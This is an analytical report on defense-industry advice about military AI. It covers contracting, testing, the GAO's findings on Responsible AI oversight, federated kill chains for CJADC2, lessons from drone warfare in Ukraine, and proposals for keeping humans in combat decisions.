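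To argue for protecting private data, NDIA incorrectly wrote that a trained model has "a perfect memory" of every dataset it has processed. Models can reproduce some of their training data closely, but they do not retain all of it. The worry is still reasonable, because a model trained on one contractor's designs could reveal useful details to another contractor. NDIA asked who could use a model trained on restricted data from several contractors, which is the problem the maintenance pilot would have faced.

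NDIA also asked who would be liable if an AI system generated a faulty repair procedure and someone got hurt. It did not answer directly, but wanted "reasonable indemnities and limitations of liability" for problems with training data. For copyright, it proposed a waiver based on a federal law under which an owner seeks compensation from the government instead of the contractor. These terms might well attract small companies that can't afford a long legal negotiation. They would also move some risk to taxpayers, and NDIA did not estimate how much.

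### NDIA's advice on testing

NDIA recommended a framework for independent verification and validation, in which someone other than the developer checks that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. It suggested Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for hazards in the interactions between parts of a system as well as in individual failures. It also wanted research on formal proofs of correctness, whether training data resembles real conditions, and run time assurance.

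In run time assurance, a separate safety mechanism monitors the AI while it operates and intervenes if it is about to exceed set limits. NDIA's example was the X-62A, a test jet that AI agents flew in close maneuvers against a crewed F-16. Engineers do not have to predict everything the AI might do, as long as they can define the limits. Limits are easier to define for an aircraft's altitude and its distance from another jet than for software that recommends targets, where the dangerous error is a plausible but wrong answer.

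NDIA's proposals for faster security approval could conflict with this advice. It called FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services, a bottleneck for AI. It wanted agencies to reuse each other's approvals, automate vulnerability scans, and replace repeated authorizations with continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring suits products that change every few weeks, but a security scan will not detect that an update has made a model perform worse, so the Pentagon would also need to repeat performance tests.

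*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report on military AI testing by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supports the general case for this work. It calls rigorous assurance methods "more critical than ever" and argues that they should cover military policy and future operational concepts as well as technical practice. A system can pass a technical test and still be unsuitable for the way commanders plan to use it.

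### The Pentagon's roadmap

The Department of Defense's industrial base policy office later published slides titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defense*, which summarize the responses and propose actions. The slides are undated, but their contents suggest they were made in 2025. The table compares them with NDIA's letter.

| Subject | NDIA's request | Pentagon roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A clear, common definition based on NIST's work | Machines doing tasks that "normally require human intelligence" |
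| Priorities | Name the most important missions and the unwanted uses | Meet with industry to decide where to invest |
| Data | Open Pentagon data to contractors | Begin new sharing standards within a year, then deploy them |
| Intellectual property | Commercial terms, with industry normally owning models | Clear policies for industry partners |
| Testing | A framework for independent checks, plus research on methods | No action listed |
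| Workforce | Joint training, skills surveys and more security clearances | Training, a review of skills gaps and long-term career paths |
| Supply chain | Access to chips and computing, and secure AI coding tools | Domestic chip production, rare earths and alliances |
| Purchasing | Commercial terms and nontraditional contracts | More use of rapid contracts |

The two agree most on data, training and purchasing. This agreement is weak evidence that NDIA influenced the roadmap, because the office received 48 submissions and does not attribute its summary to any of them. Most defense companies would probably have asked for much the same. On supply chains, the office reports that respondents emphasized dependence on foreign suppliers, whereas NDIA worried more about large commercial buyers cornering the chip supply.

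The definition does little to solve NDIA's problem, since it still covers both a search tool and a threat predictor. Respondents suggested that the Pentagon use AI to evaluate companies' proposals, and the roadmap includes a long-term plan to speed up procurement with AI. NDIA had asked officials to tell bidders whenever they used AI to write a solicitation or choose a winner, but the roadmap's actions do not include this useful safeguard.

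Testing is the most serious omission from the office's table of actions. Elsewhere in the slides, the office repeats the Pentagon's principle that AI systems should undergo testing "across their entire life cycles" and calls safe adoption a top priority, but none of the listed actions would pay for the tests or set a standard for them.

### What GAO found in 2026

The October 2026 GAO review examined how the Pentagon carries out "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Auditors surveyed ten Pentagon organizations, including the military services, about one AI project each. Three organizations did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified operational risks, and four reported that none of their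 project's requirements matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets. GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, but they show that basic gaps remained when the auditors ran the survey in the summer of 2025, about a year after NDIA had asked for clearer standards.

The central office had few people to close those gaps. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that a 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, but that the office had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during the office's reorganization. In an earlier review, GAO had told the Pentagon to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon planned to assign job codes by September 2026 but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation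 fully.

Coordination had also broken down, as the Responsible AI Working Council, where the services are supposed to share problems and methods, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during the gap, officials in four organizations had problems that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting practices from others while building its own oversight structure. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage.

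These findings support NDIA's requests for training and common standards but suggest that NDIA expected too much of documents and tools. Its letter praised the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of assessments and software for managing risks, but the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. A toolkit also needs staff to maintain it and help people use it. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about the 2026 strategy, that building the policy, workforce and infrastructure for wide adoption is harder than removing rules.

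The survey also showed a conflict between NDIA's advice on testing and its advice on intellectual property. The Air Force told GAO that partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An independent tester can learn a lot by giving a model difficult cases and measuring its errors. But a tester who doesn't know what was in the training data may not realize that the test cases resemble it, or that it included no examples with snow. NDIA suggested that developers could share how they tested for safety and bias, which would help, but it also wanted to protect companies from disclosing proprietary information.

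A contract could resolve the conflict by giving a small group of government testers confidential access. The Pentagon would need to learn which contract terms work, but a separate GAO review of AI purchasing found that Pentagon policies did not require officials to collect such lessons, including those on data rights and testing.

### Do contractors gain from their own advice?

The obvious objection to this advice is that contractors profit from faster purchases and lighter rules. Toh and Ayoub of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, oppose industry influence on military AI policy in general, arguing that industry leaders have a growing role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake. They estimate that AI-related programs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion.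 Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that leading AI companies were "framing too much regulation as a national security liability".

Their main concern is a few technology companies such as Palantir and Anduril, so this is a criticism of the industry's position rather than a finding about NDIA or the Institute. But it applies to parts of NDIA's letter. NDIA wanted voluntary regulation, more favorable intellectual property terms, and an industry working group to define which parts of an AI system's life cycle are "of concern". It also warned that the cheap drones in the Pentagon's Replicator program might not meet the more demanding needs of larger platforms, and recommended that the Pentagon help fund contractors' own research. That may be sound engineering advice, but it also suits companies that build large platforms.

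NDIA's members and the AI companies do not always have the same interests. NDIA blamed "the broader AI industry" for hype and complained about that industry's licenses. NDIA also asked for independent testing and human control, which could cost some members money or delay their sales. The letter is therefore hard to dismiss as simple lobbying for fewer rules.

Toh and Ayoub are strongest on the risks of sacrificing testing for speed. They cite autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine, which proved error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam. They also report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, had earlier criticized a defense bill that would reduce testing requirements and disclosure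 of cost data, and said these changes had broad industry support. At least one industry group, NDIA, also asked for more testing in its letter. But speed is easier to grant than testing, which needs money and staff, so an association that asks for both may get only speed.

The Institute's own neutrality is open to question. In his slides, Seraphin describes the software project's purpose as providing "NDIA member feedback" to the Pentagon, and companies that sell commercial AI tools attended the workshop that recommended using as many such tools as possible. His slide on the research behind the 2024 purchasing report names Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, presumably as the sponsor. The project tasks listed on that slide include "advocacy strategies" for getting Congress and the Pentagon to adopt the recommendations.

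Many think tanks have sponsors and promote their proposals, and a workshop on defense software would be much less useful without the people who write it. But a forum that includes several sides can still leave out people whose job is to find faults. In its work on software and AI, the Institute could invite independent testers and critics of military AI, publish their disagreements with the companies, and name each study's sponsor beside its recommendations.

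## Papers on joint command networks and drones, 2024 and 2026

The Institute has also studied how AI and drones would fit into a fighting force once the Pentagon has bought them. Seraphin wrote *Integrated by Mission—Federated for Execution* with Miles and with Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The paper came out on September 23, 2024 (NDIA, 2024), and is about CJADC2, the Pentagon's effort to link its forces. A 2026 paper, "Beyond Attrition", is about which lessons from the drone war in Ukraine suit the United States.

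### Connecting networks and combining forces

By 2024 CJADC2 was six years old, and Seraphin and his co-authors thought it had become both more important and "increasingly nebulous". The Army, Navy and Air Force each had their own version. The CDAO and the combatant commanders, who run operations in particular regions, were fielding additional networks to share information and coordinate long-range fire.

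The four authors think the Pentagon confused interoperable communications, which let two systems exchange messages, with joint integration, which lets forces from different services plan and fight together. Integration also requires logistics, protection and a way to choose between plans. The crews of a Marine battery and a Navy destroyer might have a perfect data link and still disagree about which should fire.

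They blame this partly on incentives. The Pentagon and its suppliers mostly manage programs, so they favor networks, which they can specify and buy. Units from different services also generally combine for the first time when they arrive in the theater. In the twentieth century, common doctrine and procedures were enough to let them work together, but computerized and uncrewed systems need technical integration as well. This explanation seems good because it accounts for how several competent organizations could each build a working network without producing a joint force.

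The paper's evidence comes from a one-day symposium in December 2023, plus later interviews and analysis. NDIA's *Speaker List* (2023) includes Margie Palmieri, then the CDAO's deputy chief, and Dave Tremper, then a senior Pentagon official for acquisition integration and interoperability. They were well placed to explain why CJADC2 had stalled at headquarters, but probably less able to judge whether field units could handle the extra work the paper's approach would create.

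### How a federated kill chain works

A "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Suppose a Marine drone spots a ship, an Air Force aircraft relays the position, and a Navy missile strikes it. With a universal standard, the services would agree on one format for positions and then change all their software to use it. With a "federated" approach, each system keeps its own format, and engineers build only the two translators that this chain needs.

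Seraphin and his co-authors want the Pentagon to organize the work around specific missions like this one. Troops and engineers would decide together which available systems to combine, how to measure success, and what information those systems must exchange. They warn that defining standards from the top down could take decades to produce a single kill chain. That is a little overstated, since many American and allied ships and aircraft already share a standard data link, Link 16, although it did take decades to spread.

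In a follow-up column, the Hudson Institute points to STITCHES, software that can write some of the translators. It grew out of work funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. STITCHES connected the F-35's radar to software that recognizes targets automatically, which reduced the operator's workload. The institute also calls for "deferred concretization", which means leaving key integration decisions to people in the field, who would start with a "minimum viable kill chain" and refine it.

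Twenty systems would need twenty adapters to use a common standard, but linking every pair directly would take 190 translators. A federated force avoids most of that work by linking only the systems a mission needs. The main drawback comes later, because translators accumulate as missions multiply, and an update to one system could break every link that touches it. The paper presents the growing stock of connections as an advantage, since commanders could add one component to an old combination and get a new capability. That is probably right if someone pays to maintain the connections.

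Their advice on testing is less convincing. They suggest that the Pentagon could save time by testing systems and software individually, sometimes in simulation, before the whole chain is assembled. This would catch many faults early, but not those that arise only when systems interact. For example, a target recognition program might report 90% confidence on the assumption that half the ships in view are warships. If another system feeds it pictures of a busy fishing ground, the same score could mean that most of its "warships" are trawlers, even though both systems would have passed their own tests. NDIA's letter to the Pentagon two months earlier had recommended a method for finding hazards in the interactions between parts, which a federated kill chain needs more than most systems do.

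Leaving decisions to the field makes this harder. A team in the Pacific could connect recognition software to a missile launcher in a combination no one has tested. Seraphin and Miles argued in 2023 that officials must keep reassessing weapons that could become autonomous through updates, and a new connection can change a weapon just as much. An official in the theater would need authority to approve or refuse each combination.

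Evidence from Ukraine supports the general emphasis on integration. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, a November 2026 commentary from a British defense think tank, finds that AI and automation have mattered less to operational success than efforts to join capabilities into coherent digital systems. But it also credits "strong authority", which suggests that bottom-up work alone is not enough, since field units can quickly build the links they need but can't make another service open its data.

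### Who would direct, pay and integrate

The paper's sixth principle is that organization and culture are bigger obstacles than technology. Yet its executive summary does not specify who should set direction or control the money, and it mentions the CDAO only as one of the bodies already fielding networks. *Joint Integration Emerging as the Solution for CJADC2*, a separate commentary by Clark and Patt, is much more specific. It gives their own view of bills then before the Senate, not the Institute's advice. The table shows the division of work they endorsed.

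| Task | Responsible official or office |
|---|---|
| Identify the most pressing problems | Combatant commanders |
| Prototype concepts and combinations of systems | Assistant secretary for mission capabilities |
| Buy parts that today's force lacks | Executive director for acquisition integration and interoperability |
| Integrate the hardware and software, and answer for the funds | CDAO |
| Manage individual contributions | Program offices in the services and in research and engineering |

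Clark and Patt call funding the most significant roadblock. Program sponsors are used to buying ships, aircraft and vehicles, and often no program's budget covers the software that connects them. The Senate's appropriations bill would have moved several budget lines for software, networking and integration to the CDAO, giving one office both the task and the money.

This arrangement is sensible, although it makes the CDAO accountable for engineers who work for other people. An office in that position depends on its rank to settle disputes, and the CDAO stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary in 2025.

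The CDAO did become a major integrator, mostly through the Maven Smart System. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point reports that the CDAO funds Maven, which serves most combatant commands and has a contract ceiling of $1.3 billion. Maven now gives commanders the shared picture that the 2024 paper called for. But if every service has to fit its data to Maven, its formats become a universal standard in practice, and the Pentagon becomes more dependent on the vendor. In the 2024 paper, federation was meant to spread work among many suppliers.

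The Institute has also examined the people who run technology offices. In *Emerging Tech Horizons*, Seraphin discussed Jae Yu's report on the scientific education and experience of senior Pentagon civilians across 14 critical technology areas. Yu recommends strengthening the technical workforce at that level. This would help an AI office judge vendors' claims, though a well-qualified director would still need a budget and the authority to spend it.

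### "Beyond Attrition"

According to the Hudson Institute column, drones without integration provide only "mass that lacks adaptability or resilience". Anna Kim, a research fellow at the Emerging Technologies Institute, and Matt Dooley address a similar problem in "Beyond Attrition: Interpreting the Limits of Lessons from Ukraine for Future US Force Development", published by early June 2026. Dooley runs the company Fidelium and chairs NDIA's Robotics Division.

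According to the Institute's podcast, Kim and Dooley make two main claims in the paper. The first is that the United States cannot copy Ukraine's "iteration under fire" wholesale, because its own laws and industry are different. The second is that the Army should combine attritable drones with its existing vehicles and other "maneuver platforms" instead of choosing between them.

Improving equipment during a war depends on very short distances between its users and makers. When Russian jamming defeats a drone's radio, the crew can tell the manufacturer, who changes the frequency and sends a new batch. In *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, Buzzard (2026) describes engineers who believe their job is to "innovate for the military and innovate with the military". He led the American and NATO commands that support Ukraine and made more than 30 trips there in two years.

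Ukraine builds far more drones than the United States plans to buy. The Australian Army Research Centre counts more than 500 Ukrainian drone companies and an annual output of 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones by 2025. A pilot steers an FPV drone through its camera, usually into a target, and Ukraine uses more than 200,000 of them a month. Novelly (2026), in *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*, reports that the country will build over 5 million drones in 2026. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program aims to buy more than 300,000 cheap drones by 2027, according to The Cipher Brief, and Ukraine would use that many in about six weeks.

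Some of the American obstacles are laws. The Pentagon must generally wait for Congress to appropriate money for a purpose, and it may not buy drones with certain Chinese parts, such as cameras and flight controllers, which Ukrainian makers have used widely. Other obstacles were only policies. *Beyond the Gauntlet*, from Inside Unmanned Systems, describes how the Pentagon has begun to treat small drones more like expendable munitions than aircraft, so that units can buy, test and change them more easily. The claim that the US system prevents copying is therefore only partly right, and it will be less accurate if Congress changes the law.

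Ukraine also started with a poor system. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a think-tank report based on dozens of interviews, describes an inherited defense industry "riddled with corruption" and resistant to change. Ukraine built its new drone sector in three years under the pressure of war. The United States cannot and should not want to copy that pressure, but the example suggests that a bad starting point does not justify moving slowly. Ruzic's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), published in an Army War College journal, reaches a similar conclusion. It treats Ukraine as a distinct wartime system, as Kim and Dooley would, but argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological.

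### Should drones replace other weapons?

Kim and Dooley's second claim is stronger. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that tactical drones account for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damages or destroys. That is a large share for a cheap weapon, but artillery, mines, missiles and other weapons account for the rest. The share also doesn't show what drones could do alone, because a minefield may stop a tank before a drone destroys it. Buzzard saw Ukrainian command posts combining unmanned systems with electronic warfare, artillery and intelligence, which is much closer to combined arms than to a drone-only force.

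A typical FPV drone flies perhaps 10 or 20 kilometers, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. A drone for the Pacific needs more range or a ship to carry it, and both cost money.

However, people can use these differences as an excuse. In *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan*, Andreasen (2026) writes that he became certain while living in Kyiv that the US Army would struggle in the kind of fight he saw there. His warning applies less to Kim and Dooley, who want drones throughout the force, than to people who read only the title of their paper. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a RAND paper, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) are more ambitious. They think large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces, but they also find that the Pentagon faces many obstacles.

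NDIA represents makers of both vehicles and drones, and the conclusion that the Army should keep its vehicles and add drones suits them. That is a reason to ask for evidence from exercises. Some could come from the Army's Project Convergence experiments and its Human Machine Integrated Formation effort, which Kim and Dooley also discussed on the podcast. A fair trial would compare the losses of two battalions with the same budget, one with its usual vehicles plus drones and the other with fewer vehicles and more drones.

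### Replicator and the barriers to adoption

Replicator is the best American test of these claims so far. Hicks, then deputy secretary, announced it in August 2023 at NDIA's emerging technologies conference and promised to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for it over two years. According to press reports, hundreds of systems had been delivered by the August 2025 deadline.

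Replicator's record supports Kim and Dooley's point about production. The program had the deputy secretary's attention and its own money, but it still seems to have missed its target by a wide margin. The record supports their point about law less strongly, because the choice of products also mattered. One of the first weapons the program picked was the Switchblade 600. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that a smaller relative, the Switchblade 300, cost more than 100 times as much as a typical $500 FPV drone.

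Prices like that would also make Drone Dominance unaffordable. At $50,000 each, 300,000 drones would cost $15 billion, more than the $13.4 billion that The Cipher Brief reports for all autonomous military systems in the fiscal 2026 budget. At $2,000 each, they would cost $600 million. The Pentagon now wants unit costs in the low thousands for some models, so it can probably afford the drones if American factories can make them at that price.

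Replicator also had the problem described in the 2024 paper. The Pentagon had to buy separate software so that drones from different companies could communicate and act together. A federated approach might have helped, but drones that share a task in real time need closer coordination than a drone that passes one position to a missile.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks that could slow the Pentagon's AI plans. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's forces, industry and universities. According to GovAI's abstract, he believes AI already plays a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but wider adoption could be harder, especially in physical autonomous systems. This fits the contrast between Replicator and GenAI.mil,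 the Pentagon's chatbot service. Millions of staff can open a website the day it launches, while each new drone unit needs airframes, batteries, radio frequencies and somewhere to practice.

### Keeping drones useful

Kim and Dooley also discuss the difficulty of producing, sustaining and training with drones at the scale of a future war. Few units will spend a day repairing a $2,000 attritable drone, so they mostly need replacements, fresh batteries and software that keeps up with enemy jamming. Stockpiled drones that worked in 2026 may be nearly useless by 2028. The analyst Bondar told The Cipher Brief that success depends on "constant iteration", and that Russia has made dozens of modifications to its Shahed attack drones. The Pentagon should therefore care at least as much about how quickly a factory can change its design as about how many drones it has in storage.

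Training has to keep pace with those changes. On another episode of the Institute's podcast, guests from NDIA's human systems conference discussed how new technology often arrives before the people who must use it are ready. Soldiers need to learn how far to trust an autonomous drone. A soldier who has only seen it work on a clear range may rely on it too much in smoke, while one who has watched it chase a decoy may never use it again. Practice in bad conditions would help with both mistakes, and cheap drones make it practical because a unit can afford to crash them.

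Neither of the Institute's two papers appears to have received a published review from outside the organizations that produced it. The lively debate about Ukraine's lessons has mostly not involved either paper.

### Seraphin on taking people out of the loop

Better integration and more capable drones both make it easier to remove people from combat decisions. Seraphin told Aerospace America in April 2026 that AI could produce "the ultimate autonomous systems" and that taking people out of the loop in combat "creates concern". But he also expects unmanned systems and faster processing of threat information to strengthen deterrence. He wants a group, ideally international, to work out which uses people are comfortable with.

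Seraphin's "four-sided table" would seat the military user, a lawyer who can write treaties, a company representative who knows which rules would let AI businesses survive, and a technical specialist. Seraphin thinks the specialist is often missing and could balance the others. That is a good reason to include one, but many of the people who understand military AI best work for the companies that sell it or the agencies that buy it. A specialist with no stake in the product would be a better check on both. The table also leaves out civilians who live where the weapons would operate and the humanitarian groups that often speak for them.

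Seraphin suggests that governments could develop rules for autonomous weapons the way they did for landmines. Humanitarian campaigners did much to bring about the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, China and Russia did not, and several of Russia's neighbors moved to leave it in 2025. Major powers could easily stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons too, and countries that joined could later leave.

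The 1996 protocol restricting mines, a narrower agreement, is probably the better model. Its parties include the United States, China and Russia. It requires at least 90% of antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, which an engineer can check by laying a hundred mines and counting the failures. It is harder to check whether a drone's software leaves enough room for human judgment, but a limit on how long the drone may search for a target, or how far it may travel from its launch point, would be much easier to test.
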